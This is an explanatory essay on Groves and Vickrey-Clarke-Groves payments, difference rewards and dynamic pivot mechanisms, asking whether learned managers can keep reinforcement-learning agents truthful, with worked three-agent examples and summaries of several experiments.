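# Learned Managers and Groves Payments: Can Reward Adjustment Keep Learning Agents Truthful?

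## What Groves payments guarantee and what the guarantee assumes

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to bring about a desired result, even though each holds information that nobody else has. The Groves payment is one of its most general tools. It applies when a group must choose one outcome and each member's valuation, meaning what each possible outcome is worth to that member, is private. The party in charge asks for the valuations, picks the outcome with the highest reported total, and pays each member what the others gain from that outcome. Each member's interest then matches the group's, so no one gains by lying.

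The scheme dates from the 1970s and was designed for human managers. In artificial intelligence, the members may be learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The manager may also be a learning system, one that adds to or subtracts from the agents' rewards and revises these payments with experience. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, proposed payments of this family to charge learning agents for the harm they do to others. But the proof that agents will report honestly assumes that the payment rule is fixed and that each agent makes the report that is best for it. A learned manager may change the rule, and learning agents may not find their best report.

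### The payment and the proof

Take three agents, A, B and C, that share a machine and must all run on one of two schedules.

| Agent | Value of schedule X | Value of schedule Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

X is worth 5 to the group and Y is worth 4, so X is the better choice. If the manager asks for the values and picks the option with the higher total, with no payments, B gains by reporting 5 for Y. Y then wins by 6 to 5, B gets 3 instead of nothing, and the group is worse off by 1.

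Payments can remove the temptation to misreport. In the model in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979), agent $i$ has a valuation $v_i(d)$ for each outcome $d$, and the manager adds a transfer $t_i$, which is a charge if negative. The agent's utility is $v_i(d) + t_i$. This form is restrictive when the agents are people, because it requires a unit of money to be worth the same to a person whatever the outcome and however rich they already are. The form holds by construction for an agent trained to maximise the sum of its environment's reward and the manager's transfer.

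Each agent sends a report $w_i$, which may differ from its true valuation. The manager picks the outcome $d(w)$ with the highest total of reported values and makes the transfer

$$t_i(w) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d(w)) + h_i(w_{-i}).$$

The sum is the total value the others report for the chosen outcome. The term $h_i$ can be any function of the others' reports $w_{-i}$, but it must not depend on agent $i$'s own report.

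The proof that honesty is best takes a few lines. Hold the others' reports fixed, whether they are honest or not. If agent $i$'s report leads to outcome $d$, its utility is

$$v_i(d) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d) + h_i(w_{-i}).$$

The last term stays the same whatever $i$ reports, so $i$ wants the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two terms. The manager maximises $w_i(d) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d)$. If $i$ reports $w_i = v_i$, the two expressions are the same, so the manager picks the outcome $i$ would have picked, and no other report can do better. This argument doesn't assume that the other agents are honest, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the others do.

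If $h_i$ is zero, the manager pays each agent the full value that the others get. In the example, A would receive 0 and B and C would receive 5 each, so the manager would pay 10 to settle a choice worth 5. The usual remedy is the Clarke charge, which sets $h_i$ to minus the highest total that the others could have reached without agent $i$. Each agent then pays its externality, which is the loss its presence causes the others. The resulting scheme is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

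Without A, the manager would choose Y and the others would have 4. With A, it chooses X and they have 0, so A pays 4 for a schedule worth 5 and keeps 1. B and C pay nothing, because X would win without either of them. If B instead reports 5 for Y, then Y wins. A and C together get 1 instead of the 5 they could have had without B, so B pays 4 for something worth 3. The lie leaves B worse off by 1, and the group's total value also falls by 1. If $h_i$ is zero, B's payoff is higher, but lying still lowers it by 1, from 5 to 4. A cannot get X for less by understating its value, because any report above 4 wins at the same price and any report below 4 loses A its gain of 1.

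### Where the scheme came from

The idea has three origins. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed a sealed-bid sale in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders cannot gain by misreporting their value, because bidding too low can only lose them a worthwhile purchase and bidding too high can only win them one at a loss. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) proposed a similar payment rule for goods that everybody shares. Each participant pays a fixed charge, plus or minus a variable charge for changing the amount supplied. The fixed charge is based on an assigned share of the cost and the others' reported demand, so participants cannot change it through their own reports.

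In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a firm whose head coordinates semi-independent divisions. Each division keeps its own profit and receives from the head a payment equal to what the head expects the other divisions to earn, given the messages received, minus a constant. His theorem is weaker than the proof above because it shows only that accurate messages maximize each division's expected profit when the other divisions also send accurate messages. It also requires the divisions' private information to be statistically independent. Holmström credits Groves and Loeb (1975) with extending the result to dominant strategies, and notes that Clarke had already proved this for valuations that vary along a single dimension.

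### Stronger and weaker kinds of honesty

The difference between those two theorems matters once agents learn. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the others are actually doing, so honesty may last only as long as the others are honest too. Profit-sharing, which Groves discusses as a common alternative, has this weakness. Suppose the manager waits until the schedule has run and then pays each agent so that it ends up with the group's true total. If all three agents are honest, B gets X and ends with 5, the most available. If C instead exaggerates and reports 2.5 for Y, an honest B helps Y win by 5.5 to 5 and ends with 4. B does better to offset C's lie by falsely reporting only 2 for Y, which keeps X in place and leaves B with 5.

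Under the Clarke charge B has no such reason. The charge uses C's reported 2.5, so an honest B pays 2.5 for a schedule worth 3 and keeps 0.5. Pushing the choice back to X would leave B with nothing. Honesty is a dominant strategy for B, so it remains B's best choice even when C lies, but C's lie still leaves the group with the worse schedule.

Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, distinguishes two equilibrium concepts weaker than dominance. In an ex post Nash equilibrium, which profit-sharing achieves, an agent's strategy is best whatever the others' valuations turn out to be, provided that the others follow their own equilibrium strategies. In a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, it is best only on average, under the agents' shared beliefs about those valuations.

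Approximate truthfulness relaxes the requirement in another way, by counting a rule as truthful up to ε if no agent can gain more than ε by misreporting. If a manager with imperfect estimates charged B only 2.5 for changing the choice to Y, where the correct charge is 4, B would gain 0.5 by exaggerating. An approximate guarantee limits the size of such a gain, but a patient learner might still find and take it.

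### No other payment does the same job

Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that Groves payments are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy while the manager always picks the outcome with the highest total value. This leaves little room for a learned manager to discover a better rule. Their proof relied on a very wide range of possible valuations, but Holmström extended the result to any range within which one valuation can change smoothly into any other, which includes every convex set of valuations.

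In the example, B and C together value Y at 4, so the Clarke rule charges A exactly 4 for X. If the manager charged 3, an A that valued X at 3.5 would report 5, get X and gain 0.5, although Y was the better schedule. If the manager charged 4.5, an A that valued X at 4.2 would give up X, although X was the better schedule. Only a charge of 4 keeps A honest whatever its value for X. If that value could only be 5 or 2, any charge between those numbers would keep A honest. Holmström shows that uniqueness can fail when the range of valuations has this kind of gap.

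If valuations vary continuously, a learned payment rule that is exactly truthful and always picks the best outcome must be a Groves rule, and it can differ from other Groves rules only in $h_i$. Even if the rule only has to be truthful on average, its payments must still equal Groves payments in expectation, according to Holmström, at least when the agents' private information is independent.

### Agents that learn

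Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. In Ng and colleagues' formulation, the agent chooses an action in each cycle, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action (possibly at random) based on the history so far, to maximise its expected total future reward. It does not know how the environment works, so it must learn from experience, either by building a predictive model or by directly estimating how much reward each action leads to. The agent's horizon is the number of future cycles whose rewards it counts. A myopic agent counts only the current cycle's reward, while a forward-looking agent will give up reward now for more later. When there are several agents, each one's reward can depend on what all of them do, which is how externalities arise.

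No-regret learning is a standard of performance for an agent that faces the same kind of choice round after round. Write $u_t(a)$ for what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the action the agent took. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t),$$

the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret learner keeps $R_T/T$ heading to zero (or below) whatever the others do. A common method gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have paid well, and chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights.

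Suppose B learns this way under the Clarke charge while A and C stay honest. B loses 1 each time it reports 5 for Y, so the share of rounds in which it does so must shrink toward zero. But reports of 3, 1 and 0 all leave X in place and earn B nothing, and the no-regret property does not require B to favour the true one. The regret measure also holds everyone else's past behaviour fixed, so it leaves out any effect that B's reports had on what the other agents, or a learning manager, did later.

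### What the proof takes for granted

The few lines of the proof rely on six conditions. Learning puts pressure on all of them, though not equally.

1. The manager fixes its rule in advance and keeps to it. Parkes points out that if an auctioneer cannot commit to the second price, the sale starts to resemble one in which winners pay their own bids, and bidders shade accordingly. A manager that retrains on the agents' behaviour has no fixed rule across rounds, so a forward-looking agent may accept a loss today to change tomorrow's payments. Vickrey saw this in 1961. A state agency that set prices from traders' reports and actions would give the traders a reason to distort both, and when conditions kept changing the agency would struggle to persuade them that such tactics could not move future prices.

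2. The chosen outcome maximises the reported total. Suppose a badly trained manager counts A's value for X as 2 lower than A reports. An honest A then loses to Y by 3 to 4, while an A that reports 7 wins, pays 4 and gains 1. In many learning settings, moreover, the manager picks nothing at all, and the outcome is whatever the agents' actions produce.

3. The manager knows the others' values, at least as reported. The Clarke charge asks for more than the chosen outcome: A's charge of 4 is the value to B and C of a schedule that never ran. A manager that sees only behaviour has to estimate such numbers.

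4. An agent's report moves its payment only through the outcome. If the manager fits a single model to everyone's data, B's past reports can find their way into the formula that sets B's own charge, and the term $h_i$ is then no longer out of B's reach.

5. Agents act singly. Vickrey's argument explicitly excludes collusion among bidders, and Clarke sets side arrangements aside before returning to them. The proof covers a lie by B or a lie by C, but not one that they tell together.

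6. Agents find their best response. Groves remarks in a footnote that economic theory generally assumes a producer "will leap to garner" an extra penny. Learning agents have to discover the penny first, and they can settle somewhere else. If B reports 10 for Y and A reports 0 for X, while C stays honest, then Y wins and nobody pays anything. A could overturn the choice only by reporting more than 11 for X, and would then pay 11 for something worth 5. No agent gains by changing its report alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of a truthful mechanism, with two agents lying and the worse schedule running.

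## Writing the Groves payment as a reward adjustment

To pay learning agents a Groves transfer, a manager need not ask them anything, so long as it can see their raw rewards. A raw reward is what the environment gives an agent before the manager adds or subtracts anything. Write $r_i(a)$ for agent $i$'s raw reward when the agents take the joint action $a$, and $G(a)$ for the sum of all the raw rewards. The manager adds the other agents' raw rewards to the agent's own, plus a term $h_i$ that depends only on the others' actions $a_{-i}$. The agent ends up with

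$$r_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(a) + h_i(a_{-i}) = G(a) + h_i(a_{-i}).$$

If $h_i$ is zero, every agent receives the group's total, which researchers in multi-agent learning call a team reward. This is a Groves payment computed from realised rewards, and also the profit-sharing that Groves discussed as an alternative to his scheme.

### From reports to actions

Suppose the joint action $a^*$ maximizes the total $G$. No agent can raise $G$ by changing only its own action, so $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium under a team reward. The payment guarantees nothing stronger. When agents submitted reports, honesty was dominant because the manager searched for the best outcome on each agent's behalf. When the agents' actions determine the outcome, nobody does this search, and an agent's best action can depend on what the others do.

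Let A, B and C each set a switch to X or Y, and let the machine run only if all three switches agree. Otherwise everyone gets 0. On raw rewards alone, A wants three Xs, while B and C want three Ys. The team reward ends this conflict, since every agent now gets 5 if they all choose X and 4 if they all choose Y. But A's best setting is still whatever the other two have chosen, so A has no dominant strategy. Three Ys is also an equilibrium, because any agent that moves to X alone brings everyone down from 4 to 0. (An agent would have a dominant action if the total were a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent.)

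Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, note that the Nash equilibria of such a system are local maxima of the total, so they need not be the best outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that if agents change their actions one at a time, and only when the change improves their reward, each change raises $G$. The agents therefore cannot cycle and must eventually stop, but where they stop depends on where they started, so three agents that begin near Y can stay there.

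The manager can instead go back to using the agents' reports. In the protocol of Ng and colleagues, each agent submits a value for every joint action at every step, the manager picks the joint action with the highest total, and each agent pays the Clarke charge. This returns the search to the manager and requires large reports. With ten agents and five actions each, every agent must value almost ten million joint actions at each step.

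### Difference rewards

A team reward is also hard to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a signal-to-noise problem. In a large system, so many other things affect the total that an agent can hardly detect the effect of its own action. They measure this by a reward's learnability, which is roughly how much the reward changes when the agent's own state changes, divided by how much it changes when the other agents' states do. Their example is a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose actions have almost no visible effect on the output of the American economy.

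Their remedy is to subtract a second total from the first. In its simplest form, the difference reward is

$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $c_i$ is a default action that replaces the agent's own while everything else stays as it was. Wolpert and Tumer call their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles the change in the total if the agent had never existed. Much of what the other agents contribute appears in both terms and cancels.

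If the others' actions don't depend on agent $i$'s, agent $i$ cannot affect the second term, which serves as $h_i$ in the Groves formula. Any change in agent $i$'s action then changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this alignment holds whatever default the designer picks, although the default affects how easy the reward is to learn from. The subtraction does not remove bad equilibria. For example, when all three switches are on Y and the default is X, A gets $4 - 0 = 4$ for staying and 0 for moving to X, so it stays.

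Other rewards besides Groves payments have this alignment. Wolpert and Tumer prove that an agent's reward moves in the same direction as $G$, for every change the agent can make, exactly when it is an increasing function of $G$ whose other inputs the agent cannot affect. The square of a positive total is one example. The condition allows such rewards because it concerns only the ranking of definite outcomes. If outcomes are uncertain, an agent paid the square of the total would accept gambles that lower the average total, whereas an agent paid the total itself would not.

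Alignment can also conflict with learnability. Suppose two agents each choose a number, and the group's total is their product. A reward that depended only on the first agent's number would be free of noise. But raising that number helps the group when the second number is positive and hurts it when the second is negative, so no such reward can be aligned in both cases.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out two practical difficulties in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. Computing the second term requires either the full reward function or a simulator that the designer can reset and rerun, and a good default action may be hard to find. They avoid choosing a default by subtracting the average total over the actions the agent's policy might have taken, a variant that Wolpert and Tumer call the aristocrat utility. Castellini and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected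 learning update the same as under the team reward and only removes noise.

This reward works for an agent that follows the prescribed update, but not as a payment to a strategic agent. Its average over the agent's own policy is always zero, because the subtracted term changes with the policy. An agent that chose its policy to maximise its average payment would therefore have no reason to prefer a good policy to a bad one. The method is sound because the update treats the subtracted term as a constant.

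Difference rewards come from a setting in which the designer writes the agents' rewards and knows the total. Wolpert and Tumer argue that this freedom removes the need for mechanisms that elicit honesty, such as auctions. A manager facing private valuations doesn't have that freedom, so comparing difference rewards with the Clarke charge needs more care in that case.

### When a difference reward is a Clarke charge

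Two works from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the VCG transfer and the difference reward are the same. Garrido-Merchán describes them as "the same formula serving two purposes". Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish the two because the Clarke calculation removes the agent and then recomputes the best outcome for those who remain, while a realised leave-one-out reward does not involve recomputing the outcome.

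An auction example in Garrido-Merchán's text shows how the Clarke charge differs from the difference reward. The first bidder values one item at 6, the second values the other item at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but has no use for either item alone. The best allocation serves the first two, for a total of 11. Without the first bidder, the others could get 9 by giving both items to the third, but with the first bidder present they get 5. The Clarke charge is therefore $9 - 5 = 4$, and the first bidder keeps 2. If the first bidder is instead removed while the allocation stays fixed, the others still have 5, so the difference reward is $11 - 5 = 6$. This is the bidder's whole value, so the bidder pays nothing.

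The gap in the amount matters because the difference reward and the Clarke charge create different incentives. In the earlier case, A, B and C send reports and the manager picks the schedule. Taking B out of the total but keeping the schedule that ran removes only B's own value for that schedule, so B's difference reward is just its raw reward. If B reports honestly, X runs and B gets 0. If B reports 5 for Y, Y runs and B gets 3. The lie therefore gains B 3 under the difference reward, whereas it loses B 1 under the Clarke charge.

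The problem is the subtracted term, which is what A and C get from the schedule that ran. That is 5 under X and 1 under Y, so B's lie lowers it by 4, the amount of the missing Clarke charge. Because B can change the term, it does not qualify as $h_i$.

Wolpert and Tumer's theorem already allows for this. They prove alignment when the comparison resets everything the agent affects (its "effect set"), not just its own action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives the same definition and adds that an aligned system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in the sense that no agent can gain by a change that lowers the total. When a manager picks the schedule from the reports, the schedule belongs to B's effect set, so the comparison must reset it to something B cannot influence.

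| Rule | What an honest B ends with | What B ends with after reporting 5 for Y | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Team reward | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Difference reward, schedule left as it ran | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference reward, schedule reset to X | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Clarke charge | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows agree because A and C would choose X without B. The Clarke charge is thus a difference reward that resets the outcome to the best available for the others. Resetting to a different fixed schedule would change the amount B ends with, but lying would still reduce that amount by 1.

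The choice of reset affects how much the manager must know. Wolpert and Tumer see it as a strength of their method that the comparison is purely fictional, since the designer evaluates $G$ at an altered history and need not predict how the system would have developed without the agent. The Clarke charge requires the manager to find the others' best alternative, which takes a model of what they could have had. However, *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that designers using Wolpert and Tumer's method will often be able to estimate only the most prominent part of an effect set. If they leave out something through which the agent can change the subtracted term, they bring back the problem that B exploited.

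Agents that act in sequence can produce the same error with no manager choosing the outcome. Suppose A sets its switch first, B and C copy it, and A's default is X. If the comparison leaves B's and C's switches where they were, A gets $5 - 5 = 0$ for choosing X. For choosing Y it gets $4 - 0 = 4$, because one X and two Ys are worth 0. A therefore learns to choose Y, the worse schedule. If the comparison instead lets B and C copy the default, A gets 0 for X and $4 - 5 = -1$ for Y.

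Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, build a difference reward for such sequences. They keep the earlier agents' actions, draw a new action for the agent in question, and let the later agents respond according to their current policies. In a simulated task with 16 agents, the squared error of their credit estimates was 30 times lower than under a shared team reward. When they trained teams of language models to write Python code, the shortfall from the best attainable reward during training was 61% lower. Those agents were cooperative and had no private valuations, so the experiments show that removing noise helps but did not test honesty. The estimates rely on a fitted model in which each agent contributes separately to the total, and they become biased when that model is wrong.

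Zhou and colleagues use the Clarke charge where honesty is at stake. Several agents built on large language models each propose an answer and report how confident they are that it is right. A platform passes on the answers with the highest reported confidence, and an agent benefits from being chosen. The adjustment to each agent's reward has four parts:

- The platform subtracts the benefit of being chosen.
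- It charges the agent for the reported value that its presence costs the others.
- It checks a random sample of answers and credits agents for correct ones, scaling up the credit to make up for the answers it did not check.
- It adds a score, also based on the checked answers, that is highest on average when the agent reports its true belief.

Adding the score breaks the kind of tie that left B free to report 3, 1 or 0 for Y, so the true belief becomes the only best report.

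The Clarke charge contributed only a small part of the improvement in the experiments. Zhou and colleagues gave each agent a tool that calculated its expected payoff from every possible report. With the score alone, agents crossed the selection cutoff by misreporting 75.3% of the time. Cancelling the benefit of selection lowered this to 2.1%, and adding the audited credit and the Clarke charge lowered it to 0.8%. The full scheme reproduced the honest selection in 85.5% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the simpler one.

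### Payments over many steps

When decisions follow one another, a choice made now can cost the others something later, and the payment must cover that too. Write $V^{\pi}(R_{-i})$ for the total reward that the agents other than $i$ can expect over an episode if the manager follows policy $\pi$, and $V^*(R_{-i})$ for the most they could expect under any policy. The dynamic VCG price is

$$p_i = V^*(R_{-i}) - V^{\pi}(R_{-i}),$$

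the best value available to the others without $i$, minus their value under the policy that the manager actually chose. In an episode of one step this is the Clarke charge.

*Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this price in a setting where only the manager acts. The agents receive rewards, report them truthfully or not, and pay at the end of the episode. If the manager knows the reported reward functions and how its actions change the state of the world, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The paper is mainly about estimating the price from data, in which case the guarantee is approximate.

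Often, though, agents learn new things as they go. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, let each agent observe fresh private information in every period and report it. The manager then picks the action that is best for the group's discounted future, and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\left[v_j(a_{-i}) - v_j(a^*)\right] + \delta\left[W_{-i}(a_{-i}) - W_{-i}(a^*)\right].$$

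Here $a^*$ is the chosen action, $a_{-i}$ is the action the manager would have chosen without $i$, $\delta$ is the discount factor, and $W_{-i}$ is the best future value for the others after the action in brackets. The first part is what the others lose now and the second is what they lose later.

Suppose that A, B and C each have one task for the machine, worth 5, 3 and 1 respectively. The machine does one task per period, and each period of delay cuts a task's value by a tenth. The best order is A, B, C. Without A, B and C would get a total of $3 + 0.9 = 3.9$. With A first, they get $2.7 + 0.81 = 3.51$, so A pays the difference of 0.39. In a single sale of the machine's time, A would pay 3 because B would lose its task's full value, whereas here B's task is only delayed.

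Bergemann and Välimäki also apply the rule to bidders who learn what an object is worth to them only by having it for a period. The best policy may give the object to a bidder whose current estimate is not the highest, because the group gains from learning more about that bidder's value. With three or more bidders, the winner can pay more than the highest estimate among the rest, since the others have lost the chance to try the object and pass it on. The winner's own discoveries do not affect the price it pays.

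For a manager that changes over time, the dynamic pivot mechanism is useful because it needs very little commitment. The plan that is best for the group today is still best tomorrow, so the manager only has to commit to the current period's transfers. But the mechanism's guarantee is weaker than dominance. Honesty is an ex post Nash equilibrium in each period, which means it is an agent's best choice if the others are honest too. Dominance fails because each report becomes part of a public history, which dishonest agents could react to in later periods. The mechanism also requires the agents' private information to be independent, and it assumes that everyone knows how actions change the agents' circumstances, which a manager that is still learning does not know.

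Ng and colleagues reach a similar guarantee for reinforcement learners, that honesty is best on average at each step if the other agents are honest. They show that an agent should report the reward it expects from now on, minus the charges it expects at later steps but not the current one. In their example, only one agent can enter a tunnel to reach a treasure, which is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first enters, pays 90 and keeps 10. If the first agent subtracts the expected charge in advance and reports 10, the second enters instead, pays 10 and keeps 80. The first agent then loses its gain of 10, and the treasure's value to the group falls from 100 to 90.

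Susan Athey and Ilya Segal's team mechanism is closer to a team reward. In each period it pays every agent the others' reported payoffs, so all of them want the highest total over time. As Bergemann and Välimäki describe the work, it allows for hidden actions as well as hidden information, and its main result is a version that balances the budget in every period. The balanced version pays an agent for the change its report makes to the others' expected payoffs. The manager averages over what the others might know, so this amount doesn't depend on what they actually report, and the manager can collect the money from them without giving them a reason to lie. However, balancing the budget weakens the truthfulness guarantee further, from dominance to a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, and the manager must know the probabilities over which it averages.

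All of these schemes have trouble when one agent knows something that affects another's reward. Suppose only A knows that running X would damage B's data and reduce B's reward by 2. X is then worth 3 to the group and Y is worth 4. If A stays silent, the manager picks X and charges A 4, because it believes that B and C get 0 from X. A keeps 1. If A tells the truth, Y runs and A gets nothing. So A gains by staying silent, even under the Clarke charge.

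Claudio Mezzetti's 2004 two-stage scheme solves this by delaying the payment. Agents first report what they know, and the manager picks the outcome. After experiencing it, they report the payoffs they received, and the manager bases each agent's transfer on the payoffs the others report. If A has kept quiet, B now reports a loss of 2. A's transfer becomes $-2 - 4 = -6$, and A ends with −1 instead of the 0 it would have had by being honest.

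This suits reinforcement learning, where rewards arrive after actions anyway, and a manager that pays a team reward already works this way. The weakness is in the second stage, where an agent's report of its own payoff affects only the others' transfers. The agent therefore has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and a learning agent would get no signal pushing it toward an honest report.

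### Who pays

With $n$ agents, a team reward requires the manager to hand out $n - 1$ times the group's total, which is 10 for A, B and C. Clarke charges never cause a deficit, and here they collect 4 from A. The dynamic pivot mechanism also never runs a deficit in any period. A deficit may not matter if the transfers are only numbers in a training signal, but it does if they are money or a limited resource such as computing time.

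A surplus can also be a problem, because the agents lose whatever the manager keeps. Sharing it among them gives them a new reason to lie. If A, B and C each get back a third of the 4, B receives 1.33. But if B reports 3.9 for Y instead of 3, X still wins, A's charge rises to 4.9, and B's share rises to 1.63.

No cleverer refund solves this in general. For three agents, the Groves transfers add up to $2W + h_A + h_B + h_C$, where $W$ is the highest total value available. To balance the budget, the manager must choose the $h$ terms so that this sum is zero whatever the valuations are. Suppose that A's value for X may be 3.5 or 0, B's value for Y may be 3 or 0, and C's value for Y may be 1 or 0. That makes eight cases. Add up the eight sums, counting a case as positive if an even number of agents have the value 0 and as negative if an odd number do. Since $h_A$ does not depend on A's value,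 each of its values appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. So do $h_B$ and $h_C$. The $W$ terms would then have to cancel too, but they come to

$$2\left[(4 - 3.5 - 3.5 + 3.5) - (4 - 3 - 1 + 0)\right] = 1.$$

So no choice of $h$ balances the budget in all eight cases. If the valuations can also take every value in between, Holmström's uniqueness result rules out any payment outside the Groves family. Therefore, no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, always pick the best outcome and always balance the budget over a wide enough continuous range of valuations.

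There is an exception when some agent has nothing private to report. If everyone knew C's value, the manager could give C whatever it collected from A and B, and C couldn't misreport to get more. Otherwise the manager must accept a surplus or a deficit, settle for a weaker kind of honesty as Athey and Segal do, or sometimes pick a worse outcome.

Clarke charges avoid a deficit, but they may drive away agents that are free to leave. Ng and colleagues show this with a seller who values a good at, say, 3 and a buyer who values it at 5. The standard Clarke charge would make the seller pay 5 for keeping its own property and give it nothing for selling, so the seller always loses by taking part. If the manager instead sets both payments to zero when there is no trade, the buyer pays 3 and the seller receives 5. Both are willing to trade, but the manager must cover the difference of 2.

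## Choosing what the manager is trained to maximise

A designer who knows the Groves formula can write it into a manager by hand. For most learned managers, the designer instead picks an objective, such as the agents' total reward, and the manager searches for payments that raise it. Whether the search finds a Groves payment depends on the objective and on how the agents behave while the manager trains.

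### A manager for a supply chain

In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024) trained a manager for a simulated supply chain with three factories and two suppliers. One supplier charges 2 per part and can make 100 parts a day, while the other charges 5 and can make 450. Each week for a year, every factory decides how many parts to order from each supplier. Half of a factory's reward depends on its own profit. All three factories earn the other half only if at least 80% of the retailers' orders ship on time. If they all use the cheaper supplier, parts arrive late and they lose that half, but each factory would rather another one paid the higher price.

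The manager sets a rate for each factory and supplier every week, and shows the factory its rates before it orders. The factory's bonus is proportional to its orders at those rates. Write $r_{i,t}$ for factory $i$'s raw reward in week $t$ and $b_{i,t}$ for its bonus. The manager maximises

$$J = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i (r_{i,t} - b_{i,t}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The manager therefore looks for high raw rewards and low bonuses.

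Akatsuka and colleagues ran the training ten times with the manager and ten times without, for 500 episodes each, and scored the last 25 episodes. The factories' average reward was 0.505 without the manager and 0.625 with it. Excluding the bonuses, the average with the manager was still 0.617, so most of the gain came from the factories changing their behaviour. They bought more from the expensive supplier, and the shared reward rose by more than their profits fell. The standard deviation also grew from 0.025 to 0.079, so an individual run could show much less improvement than the average.

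These bonuses are not Groves payments, because they depend on the factory's own orders and not on the other two factories' rewards. The rate might match what one more order is worth to the others, but the manager's objective does not require this. The manager also never calculates how the others would fare without that order. The factories report nothing, so the experiment could not show whether they would report honestly.

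Subtracting bonuses from the manager's score can even lead it to accept a worse outcome. Suppose B alone chooses the schedule for A, B and C. B picks Y, which is worth 3 to B and 4 to the group. To make B choose X, which is worth 5 to the group, the manager must pay a bonus of more than 3, which leaves it with a score below 2. It scores 4 if it pays nothing, so it lets B keep Y. Under the Clarke mechanism, B would be charged 4 for choosing Y and would therefore choose X.

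If the manager could impose charges, the same objective would make it charge too much. Suppose the agents report their values and the manager picks the schedule. A charge counts as a negative bonus, so the Clarke charge of 4 on A gives the manager a score of 5 + 4 = 9. Charging A its full reported value of 5 would raise the score to 10. But A would then do better to report 4.1, because it would still win and would pay only 4.1.

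The manager also sees last week's orders when it sets this week's rates. A factory could therefore order less from the expensive supplier in the hope of a higher rate, losing a little now to gain more later. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) analyses how much this kind of distortion can harm a leader that learns from a follower's actions. Akatsuka and colleagues assumed naive learners, which adapt to the rewards they get without considering how their behaviour affects the manager, and they warn that cleverer agents may try to exploit the manager.

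### Managers that anticipate learning

A payment changes the agents' total raw reward only after it changes what they learn to do. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built this delay into the manager's objective in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. They note that a manager with no limit on its payments could simply give every agent the team reward, but their own manager learns its payments by predicting each agent's next learning step.

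Let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s expected reward including payments, and $V$ the expected total of the raw rewards. The agent adjusts its policy by a small step $\eta_i \nabla_i U_i$, where $\nabla_i U_i$ is the change to its policy that raises its own reward fastest. After every agent has taken such a step, the total is approximately

$$V + \sum_i \eta_i \, \nabla_i U_i \cdot \nabla_i V.$$

The product in the sum is large when the change that helps the agent also helps the group. A Groves payment makes $\nabla_i U_i$ and $\nabla_i V$ identical. But the manager can make the product larger by paying more than the Groves amount, so the Groves payment does not maximise this objective. In the experiments, a cap of 3 on each payment and a small cost for paying limited the amounts.

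The agents played three two-player games in which each agent either cooperates or defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns an agent more reward. In Chicken, defecting is better only against a cooperator, and in Stag Hunt only against a defector. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No manager | With the manager, after 4,000 episodes | 4,000 episodes after removing the manager |
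|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The manager first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common, because punishment requires no change to rewards when nobody defects. Cooperation survived without the manager only in Stag Hunt, where neither agent gains by being the first to defect.

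The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that a payment can stop defection without being a Groves payment. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other agent does, defecting raises an agent's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. The Groves charge for defecting is 3, but any charge above 1 will stop these agents. If the gain were private and happened to be 2, a charge of 1.1 would not stop the defection, even though it would still do more harm than good. A charge of 3 would stop it, and the manager would not need to know the gain.

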